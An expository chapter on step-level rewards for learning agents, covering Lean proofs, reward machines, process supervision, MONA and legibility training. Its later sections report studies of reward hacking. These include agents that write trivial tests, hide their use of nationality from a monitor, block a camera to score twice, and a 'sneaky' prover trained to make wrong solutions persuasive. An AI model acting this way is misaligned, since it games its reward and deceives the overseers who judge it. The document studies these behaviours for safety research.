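An agent can still learn to imitate one solution path before reinforcement learning begins. The agents in *ProgRM* and MiRA both learned from demonstrations first. If every demonstration of the sales-total task used the orders page, the agent might hardly ever try a query, regardless of the milestone rewards. An evaluator who later saw it use only the orders page could easily blame the milestone list instead of the demonstrations.

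## Step feedback that leaves the route open

A milestone list ties rewards to a route because its designer has to decide in advance which steps count as progress. Step feedback can instead come from rules that apply to every route. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because a computer can check each inference without reference to the steps that follow.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as code. A proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. It then applies tactics, which are small programs that close a goal or replace it with other goals. The tactics build a complete logical argument called a proof term, and Lean's kernel checks that term against fixed rules.

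Suppose the goal is to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One proof assumes "P and Q", splits the goal into Q and P, and proves each half from the assumption. Another makes the same assumption and calls Lean's simplifier, which finishes the proof. Lean accepts both. It would reject a tactic that tried to close the goal Q with a proof of P, whatever the proof's overall strategy.

### AlphaProof's reward

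*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

Each action AlphaProof takes is a tactic, which counts as successful only if it runs without error, produces a well-formed piece of proof and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. Each tactic applied has a reward of −1, and the attempt ends when Lean verifies a full proof or the computing budget runs out. Valid tactics earn no bonus, so padding a proof with pointless but valid steps lowers its score.

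The penalty is the same for every tactic, so it favors short proofs without specifying a route. In the sales-total task, a step penalty could push the agent onto a short route that often gave the wrong total. A finished Lean proof can't be wrong in that way, so here the penalty only favors some correct proofs over others. Which proof is shorter depends partly on the available tools. For example, Lean has a tactic that solves linear inequalities in one call, so an argument that reduces to them incurs a small penalty. The agent may be unable to complete an argument that the library doesn't support, and the team used a different system for the Olympiad's geometry problem because of gaps in the library.

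When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof's reward counts only the longest branch. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. Suppose one proof splits its goal into two parts that take 10 tactics each, and another splits it into parts that take 3 and 14. Including the split, the first proof uses 21 tactics and scores −11, while the second uses 18 and scores −15, so the proof with more tactics scores higher. A designer can thus favor one form of solution even when the check on each inference is neutral.

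### Scoring each tactic in training

AlphaProof's reward doesn't distinguish good tactics from bad ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's verdicts to score each tactic. The model writes a whole proof at once. If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from these scores and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic.

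If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a tactic in a successful proof gets +0.75. In a failed proof, a valid tactic gets −0.30 and an invalid one −0.35. Lean applies the same rules to every strategy, but training discourages a sound strategy that the agent can't yet finish almost as strongly as it discourages an error. When all eight attempts fail, valid tactics get −0.05 and invalid ones −0.10, so the model still learns to avoid invalid tactics, whereas outcome-only GRPO would provide no training signal.

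With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of competition-style problems before the combined training and 59.2% after it. Outcome-only training reached about 57.9%, and tactic scores alone reached 56.8%. On a second benchmark, the combined training made no difference (19.1% before, 19.0% after). Step scores therefore didn't reduce the number of problems the model could solve in many attempts. The model's choices did become less random. Kim and Yun argue that it hadn't collapsed onto a few outputs, because the average length of its proofs stayed stable. But a model could lose several strategies without changing its average proof length.

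They found a clearer preference in the time limit for checking proofs. Lean had 15 seconds per proof in the main experiments, and limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. They attribute this to short limits discarding complicated proofs and pushing the model toward "concise, canonical" ones. That seems to have helped on these benchmarks, but a valid proof by an unusual method would count as a failure if Lean needed 20 seconds to check it.

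*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) found little benefit in adding rewards for proof style. It compared a success-or-failure reward with three more detailed rewards, based on the number of tactics, how much automation each tactic uses, and how each tactic changes the number of open goals. Only the reward based on the number of tactics improved results, and the gain was slight. Rewarding a reduction in open goals could also discourage proof by induction, which begins by turning one goal into two.

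### A proof by an unexpected route

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximation a standard method provides, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, said the AI-written proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a way of writing a short label as a long string, so that a test can check it by reading only a few symbols.

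Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a different code, the half-space code, which she considers natural. If a designer had rewarded progress toward that kind of proof, the new construction would probably have received very little reward. Lean can check a proof without the designer having to predict which code it will use. The new proof came with a Lean certificate at a time when, Aaronson reports, humans had understood hardly any of the newly released proofs.

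The proof is a good example of a novel route that a computer can check step by step, but it doesn't establish which training reward produced it. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the released papers, the papers came from an unreleased internal model. That model could have learned from finished proofs, scores on individual steps, or both. A formal proof can also be written after the main idea has been found in ordinary prose.

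A checker does require an exact statement of the goal. A committee of physicists and mathematicians faced this problem when reviewing OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question is whether the proof establishes the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. A training reward tied to the weaker statement would have given full credit to a proof that fell short of the goal.

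Inexact statements do less harm as practice problems. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text. A mistranslated problem was still well defined, so the agent could try to prove or disprove it.

### Reward machines

Most tasks have no rules like Lean's, but a designer can still list more than one way to do them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with a reward and an event that software can detect. The automaton starts in one state and follows an arrow whenever its event occurs, so its current state records which part of the task the agent has done.

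In one example, a simulated robot has to bring both coffee and mail to an office. In the diagram of the task, one arrow leads from the start to "has coffee" and another to "has mail". Both states lead to "has both", and delivery ends the task. The robot can fetch either item first, depending on which is closer, whereas a fixed list of steps would force it to use one order.

Even when branches leave the route open, the learning method can restrict it again. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition between the reward machine's states and rewards it for reaching the next state quickly. The robot learned fast but went to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one made the whole trip shorter. Another method learned a single policy for the whole task and used each experience to learn about every state of the reward machine.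 With basic Q-learning, this second method is guaranteed to find the best policy for the reward machine, provided the agent keeps trying every action.

The best policy for the reward machine may still not be the best for the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that the two are guaranteed to match in general only if the machine includes every way of achieving the task. They describe the conditions and effects of each available high-level action, and a planning program generates every plan, so nobody has to write the routes by hand. For example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or from wood and grass in a toolshed. They prove that the best policy for a machine with all the plans is at least as good as the best policy for a machine with only one.

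In one test, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, and from one starting point the gem was the best choice. The agent with all the plans and an agent with only the gem plan both collected it in 60 steps. An agent whose machine specified a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps, and one whose machine specified an iron bridge still couldn't finish after 10 million training steps. This is direct evidence that limiting an agent to a single plan can make it perform worse. But across the experiments, the agents with all the plans learned more slowly than those with one, because they had more possibilities to explore.

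### A reward machine for the sales total

A reward machine for the sales-total task could have two branches. One goes from the start through "orders page open", "month filtered" and "file exported". The other goes directly to "query run", and the agent can also switch to it from any state on the first branch. Reporting a correct total earns a reward of 1 from any state.

Besides listing both routes, the designer has to make their rewards for progress match. At 0.2 per arrow, the orders page would still average 1.3 and the query only 1.1. To correct this, the designer can give "query run" the same value as "file exported", 0.6, and reward only the difference in value when the agent moves between states. Switching from the orders page to the query then earns 0.4, so the agent can't collect the full amount twice. The query then averages 1.5 and the orders page 1.3, which restores the true margin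 of 0.2.

Suppose the shop's accounting system also emails a monthly summary, and an agent that reads it reports the correct total 95% of the time. The designer didn't know about the email, so the machine has no arrow for it:

| Route | Success rate | Average reward if the agent keeps the progress rewards | Average reward if it repays them at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders page | 70% | 1.30 | 0.70 |
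| Database query | 90% | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Emailed summary | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the agent keeps the progress rewards, the best route earns the least reward. Subtracting them at the end of every attempt, as in potential-based shaping, makes the best route earn the most again, but the agent gets no help finding it. A stricter machine that accepted a total only after an export or a query would give the email route no reward.

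Generating the plans automatically doesn't remove this problem. Varricchione and colleagues guarantee the best policy for the task only if the planner's description covers the events on a best route. If the description leaves out grass, the planner can't suggest a bridge made of grass rope. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions, so listing them all may be impractical even when the designer knows every action.

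### Constraints instead of plans

A constraint forbids certain actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. In the office example, the robot must deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations, and stepping on one ends the attempt with no reward. The designer has to know where the decorations are but doesn't have to choose a path around them.

For the sales total, the constraint might be "do not change any records". A machine that ends the attempt when a record changes, and otherwise rewards only a correct total, ranks the orders page, the query and the emailed summary by how often they work. The constraint "do not open the database" might protect the records equally well, but it would also rule out the query. If the owner has a good reason to keep the agent out of the database, the query isn't a valid route and losing it isn't lock-in. If the owner cares only about the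 records, a read-only connection protects them and keeps the query available.

Ending an attempt with no reward is a weak penalty for changing a record, because the agent also gets no reward when it fails. An agent that is already unlikely to find the total therefore has little reason to avoid changing a record. A negative reward for the change would give it a reason to avoid it.

Combining constraints with shaping can also produce misleading step scores. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the start of the coffee task a potential of −0.9 and every ending a potential of 0. Breaking a decoration ends the task, so a robot that does this before collecting the coffee gets an immediate reward of 0.9. The best policy stays the same, but a method that credited each step only with its own reward would teach the robot to break decorations.

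### What the designer has to know

The designs differ in what the designer must know before training and in how they treat a route that nobody expected:

| Feedback | What the designer must supply | Effect on an unexpected route |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed milestones | One way to do the task | No progress reward |
| Reward machine | Every route to be rewarded, and a way to detect its events | No progress reward |
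| Constraints | The forbidden actions, and a way to detect them | None, unless it breaks a constraint |
| Proof checker | An exact goal and complete rules of inference | Accepted if every step is valid |

Adaptive milestones can add a route after the agent has succeeded with it. Scoring progress by the change in the chance of success requires no list of milestones, but it requires a model that can finish the task from the new route.

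The proof checker can judge a step without knowing the possible routes to a proof, but few tasks outside mathematics meet its other requirements. A database rejects malformed queries, and its permissions can block forbidden ones, but a query that runs without error may still count cancelled orders or end the month in the wrong time zone. Lean accepts a tactic only if the inference is sound. The database can't make an equivalent check, because whether a query answers the question depends on what the shop's owner means by "sales".

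Most office and web tasks have the same difficulty. Software can confirm that a page loaded, a file exists or a form was submitted, but no complete set of rules determines whether an email was appropriate or a search result was the right one to open. Language models can judge such steps, but they often reject valid ones. A designer without a reliable check can still enforce a few constraints, such as the read-only connection, and let the agent learn the rest from the outcome.

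## What readable steps do for safety, and their price

An agent that learns only from outcomes may find a good route its designer didn't foresee, such as the database query. It may also find one the designer would have forbidden, such as editing the shop's records until the total passes a check. Some AI safety researchers therefore want step-level feedback to restrict the agent's route.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing for the research organisation Ought, gave three reasons to supervise an agent's steps: people can judge a step better than a distant outcome, an agent rewarded for approved steps has less reason to get results by means nobody understands, and readable steps let people catch errors early. A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* listed a similar benefit: scoring the steps of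 mathematical solutions directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) objects in detail to a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In that version, an AI system thinks for a while without access to the internet or to people, then proposes a step, such as sending a particular email. People judge how reasonable a small share of these proposals look before anyone carries them out. Training on that judgement reinforces or discourages only the thinking the system did since its previous step.

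### Judging steps instead of distant results

Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems on tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades. That trust would come from understanding how a system reaches its answer. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. If the shop's owner asked an agent whether to open a second branch, the answer might take years to prove right or wrong, but an accountant could check today whether the agent had used the correct rent.

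The premise is much weaker when the result is easy to check, as with the monthly sales total. In such cases, steps can be harder to judge than answers, as they were in the *PRO-Step* audit.

Byrnes doubts that people can judge steps well in long projects. Suppose an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. The auditor has to pick out the one proposal among perhaps a million similar ones that moves the project forward, because the system aims only for approval and could just as easily make a useless proposal that looked equally sensible. Byrnes expects this to require repeating much of the project.

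Requests for information are especially hard to judge. In another of his examples, the system asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't see whether the system is unsure, so training favors requests that would seem informative to the auditor over requests that resolve the system's uncertainty.

One partial remedy is to give auditors more time and AI tools of their own, as Ought also proposes. Byrnes accepts that this would help but thinks some of the drawback would remain. He even doubts that a system trained this way could get anything significant done. That is a prediction about future systems, and he worries that his complaints have good counter-arguments he hasn't found.

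### Less reason to use means nobody understands

Outcome measures usually can't distinguish what is good from what only seems good. Ought argues that a capable enough system trained on such a measure will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to score well. People may avoid this if they understand what each part of the system does and why it should do that well. Stuhlmüller and Byun call the result "safety by construction".

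Byrnes's first reaction was that "process" was too strong a word. People can read the steps the system writes down but not the thinking that produced them, so a tidy written plan doesn't show that the thinking behind it was tidy. Ought's solution is to keep the stretches of unreadable thinking short, a version Byrnes says he doesn't assess. Karnofsky's version allows hours of unreadable thinking between steps.

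Once he understood Karnofsky's proposal, Byrnes agreed that it solves one problem. Under ordinary training, a system might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to do it more. If the training signal doesn't depend on an action's real-world consequences, training can't reinforce that habit.

The system would still learn to propose steps that look better than they are. Karnofsky replies that this isn't the kind of tendency that leads to AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees. They disagree more about whether the system would develop goals of its own. A system that predicts auditors' judgements has to form expectations about the future, because the auditors care about the future. Byrnes thinks it will probably come to want some of those future results for itself, and may act on that in situations unlike its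 training. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes's view assumes that future AI will learn somewhat like a human brain, and he warns that it may not apply to language models.

### Catching errors early

A reviewer who reads the agent's query before it runs can stop it from changing the shop's records. This premise is the easiest to accept, but it assumes the reviewer recognises a bad step. Process reward models often approve wrong steps, and a plan that looks orderly can hide poor reasoning. Training that rewards or penalises written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

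Adding step scores to ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't remove the incentive that worries Ought either. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent then learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward. It can still learn a harmful strategy as long as every step passes inspection.

### How MONA cuts off later rewards

Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, an early action can become more likely because it pays off much later, even if nobody can explain why it helps. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, drops the later rewards. An action in state s is worth only

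r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a).

Here r_I is any reward the task gives immediately, and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or a model. The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from these forecasts.

Suppose an overseer who distrusts databases gives the sales agent a reward of 0.7 for opening the orders page and 0.2 for running the query. A correct total earns 1, but that reward reinforces only the final step, reporting the total. The reward for the query stays at 0.2 no matter how many correct totals follow it, so the agent learns to use the orders page.

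Potential-based shaping protects against this lock-in because its extra rewards cancel out. MONA cuts off later rewards, so the overseer's forecast determines the agent's route and nothing cancels its influence. A designer who uses MONA knowingly accepts some lock-in.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the rewards attached to that result, but nothing later, whereas an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which the agent has an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained on. MONA removes the paths that run through anything after the immediate result.

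How much performance the agent loses under the restriction depends on the overseer's forecasts. If approval equals the true value of acting perfectly from then on, MONA finds the best policy. If approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For instance, an overseer who always uses the orders page may never have written a query but can read the result of one. If the overseer took over just after the agent ran the query, they would report the right total 90% of the time, so an accurate forecast gives the query a score of 0.9. The agent can therefore learn a step the overseer would not have thought of.

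The agent can't learn to take a step that the overseer would fail to make use of. Suppose the best source is again the emailed monthly summary, which is right 95% of the time, and the overseer doesn't know it exists. If the agent opened the inbox, the overseer would take over, see nothing of interest and go back to the orders page, so opening the inbox is worth 0.7 and the agent has no reason to prefer it.

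A harmful plan fails for the same reason. If its first step makes sense only because of a later step the overseer doesn't foresee, the first step earns no extra approval. MONA can't distinguish a brilliant plan of this sort from a dangerous one. The standard example of a brilliant one is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, and Byrnes criticizes process supervision for the same loss. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense when a surprising strategy with a high score might be either a discovery or the result of a fault in the scoring.

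### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The main reward for the code was the share of these tests it passed.

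After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. The model with ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the size of the gain hard to generalise.

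In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised references to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the right decision 70% of the time, while using nationality gave the right decision every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

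MONA scored about that. Ordinary training scored higher, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise (less than 0.002 out of 1). When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's stayed the same. The ordinary agent was therefore using nationality, and its summaries gave the monitor no sign of it. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the agent to leave nationality out, because in one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still avoided them.

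The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the attempt. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. Two boxes earn at least 1.5, even if the agent uses all 50 allowed moves, while one box earns at most 1. The approval came from a policy that had solved the task as intended.

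Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also began MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. Besides keeping an agent from discovering the trick, MONA therefore changed the reward so that using a known trick no longer helped the agent.

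These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards works as the theory predicts, but they do little to answer Byrnes. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a complete solution of the task, which is the kind of audit he considers impractical. The other two tasks had only two steps, so there was little context for the overseer to miss.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that fits in one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that just lists the expected answer to each test. The designer has to make steps small enough to judge, and smaller steps leave the agent less room to plan for itself. One compromise is to let the reward for a step include results from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate forecasts but eventually brought the camera trick back.

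### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection weakens as approval comes to depend on what the agent's actions achieve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six designs, from the most restrictive to no restriction at all:

| Basis of the approval | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts finishing the task personally | Steps the overseer could build on |
| Overseer predicts how useful the step is to the agent | Plans the overseer can follow but perhaps not carry out |
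| Research team or prediction market makes the forecast | Plans they understand, including tricks they fail to report |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Also tricks the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Almost anything that works in the simulator |
| Agent finishes the task for real | The same as in ordinary training |

They expect the second design to often be the right one, because judging a plan is easier than inventing and executing it. The overseer can also prepare the forecasts before training, so it is acceptable for them to take a lot of time and resources.

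They tested a version of the fourth design on the loan task, in which a frozen model made the decision from each summary. The approval given to each summary was set to the reward for that decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, so the hidden strategy came back even though each step received only its own reward.

This result matters for process reward models because the labels in *Math-Shepherd* and the progress scores of Setlur and colleagues also depend on how another model finishes the solution. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude automatic labels of this kind. These labels and scores may help a model learn, but they don't limit it to steps an overseer understands.

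Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behavior and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe or how capable an agent it could train. The design also requires recognising cheating in advance, which MONA was supposed to make unnecessary.

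In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose misbehavior people could usually detect and correct. They wanted to study the tradeoff before MONA was needed.

### What readable solutions cost

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a solution's steps. A designer can reward it directly without approving or rejecting particular solution paths.

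Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained OpenAI models this way on grade-school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The two models trained in alternating rounds, so the verifier was trained on increasingly subtle mistakes and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could distinguish from the sneaky ones.

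As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same training made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more persuasive, which is a reason to keep sneaky provers away from users.

Kirchner and colleagues called the loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points. The legible model got roughly 60% of the problems right. A model trained only for correct answers got 80% right, but its solutions were hard for people to check.

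DeepSeek paid much less for a smaller improvement. To keep R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had, the developers added a reward equal to

(words in the target language) / (all words).

A solution with 180 of 200 words in the target language earns a language-consistency reward of 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered performance. The reward makes the text readable but doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound. It also doesn't favor any solution path, since a model can describe any method in one language.

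The trade-off between accuracy and readability may not be fixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They gave small models varying amounts of the start of a correct solution and measured how often the small models could finish it. The stronger a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness to weaker models. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first for helpfulness.

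So a capable model can write reasoning that weaker models can use. The comparison covers models with different training, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, so it can't establish what would be lost by making a given model more legible. It also included no human readers. One drawback seems to be length, because longer reasoning helped the small models more (a correlation of 0.68), and people may not want to read thousands of words.

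Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to detect wrong solutions. On mathematics, they flagged fewer correct solutions as wrong when the reasoning came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness, which supports the premise about catching errors. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. The researchers suspect that the small models lacked the knowledge to check the facts, however clearly the reasoning stated them.

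Step scores don't necessarily produce this kind of legibility. The average score Qwen's process reward model gave a solution had almost no correlation with how much that solution helped weaker models. A designer who wants readable steps would have to measure and reward readability separately.

### Explaining a route afterwards

MONA restricts which routes an agent learns. A designer could instead let the agent find any route that works and then require an explanation. The sales agent would learn the query from its outcomes, then tell the owner which orders it counted, which dates it used, and how to check one day's figure against the orders page.

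Kim and Lee provide the most direct evidence that this can preserve accuracy. They first trained one model, the solver, only to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's final answer. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
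| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding the explanation reduced accuracy very little. The comparison with the last row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model in that row lost far more accuracy than the one Kirchner and colleagues trained. Kim and Lee suggest that the model might have done better with room to reason before writing its proof. They used an old 7-billion-parameter model and ran no tests with people. They judged that the explanations became clearer because the samples looked shorter and better structured.

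They also call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer, even by a different argument. This may be good enough for a mathematics problem, because a sound proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish checking whether a solution is correct from finding out how the model reached it. The AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is an extreme case, since Lean had certified it before people understood it.

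Explanations of an agent's actions need a stricter standard than Kim and Lee's measure. If an agent said it got a total by filtering the orders page but took it from the database, the measure would still count the explanation as faithful as long as the number matched. The owner may also need to know whether the agent changed a record or read customers' addresses. The explanation then has to agree with a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit, though the log won't show why it acted.

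Rewarding explanations has its own risks. Farquhar and colleagues would let an agent argue for a step before the overseer scores it, but note that this makes cheating within a single step more likely. Byrnes expects explanations trained for approval to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative where the auditor can't check them. The owner should therefore prefer an explanation that includes something the owner can test, such as a day whose orders are easy to add up by hand.

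Explaining afterwards suits actions that someone can undo or ignore. For example, the agent can run a query over a read-only connection, and the owner can reject the result if the explanation fails. But before deleting records or emailing every customer, the agent has to explain the new route, and it can use that route only if the explanation convinces someone.
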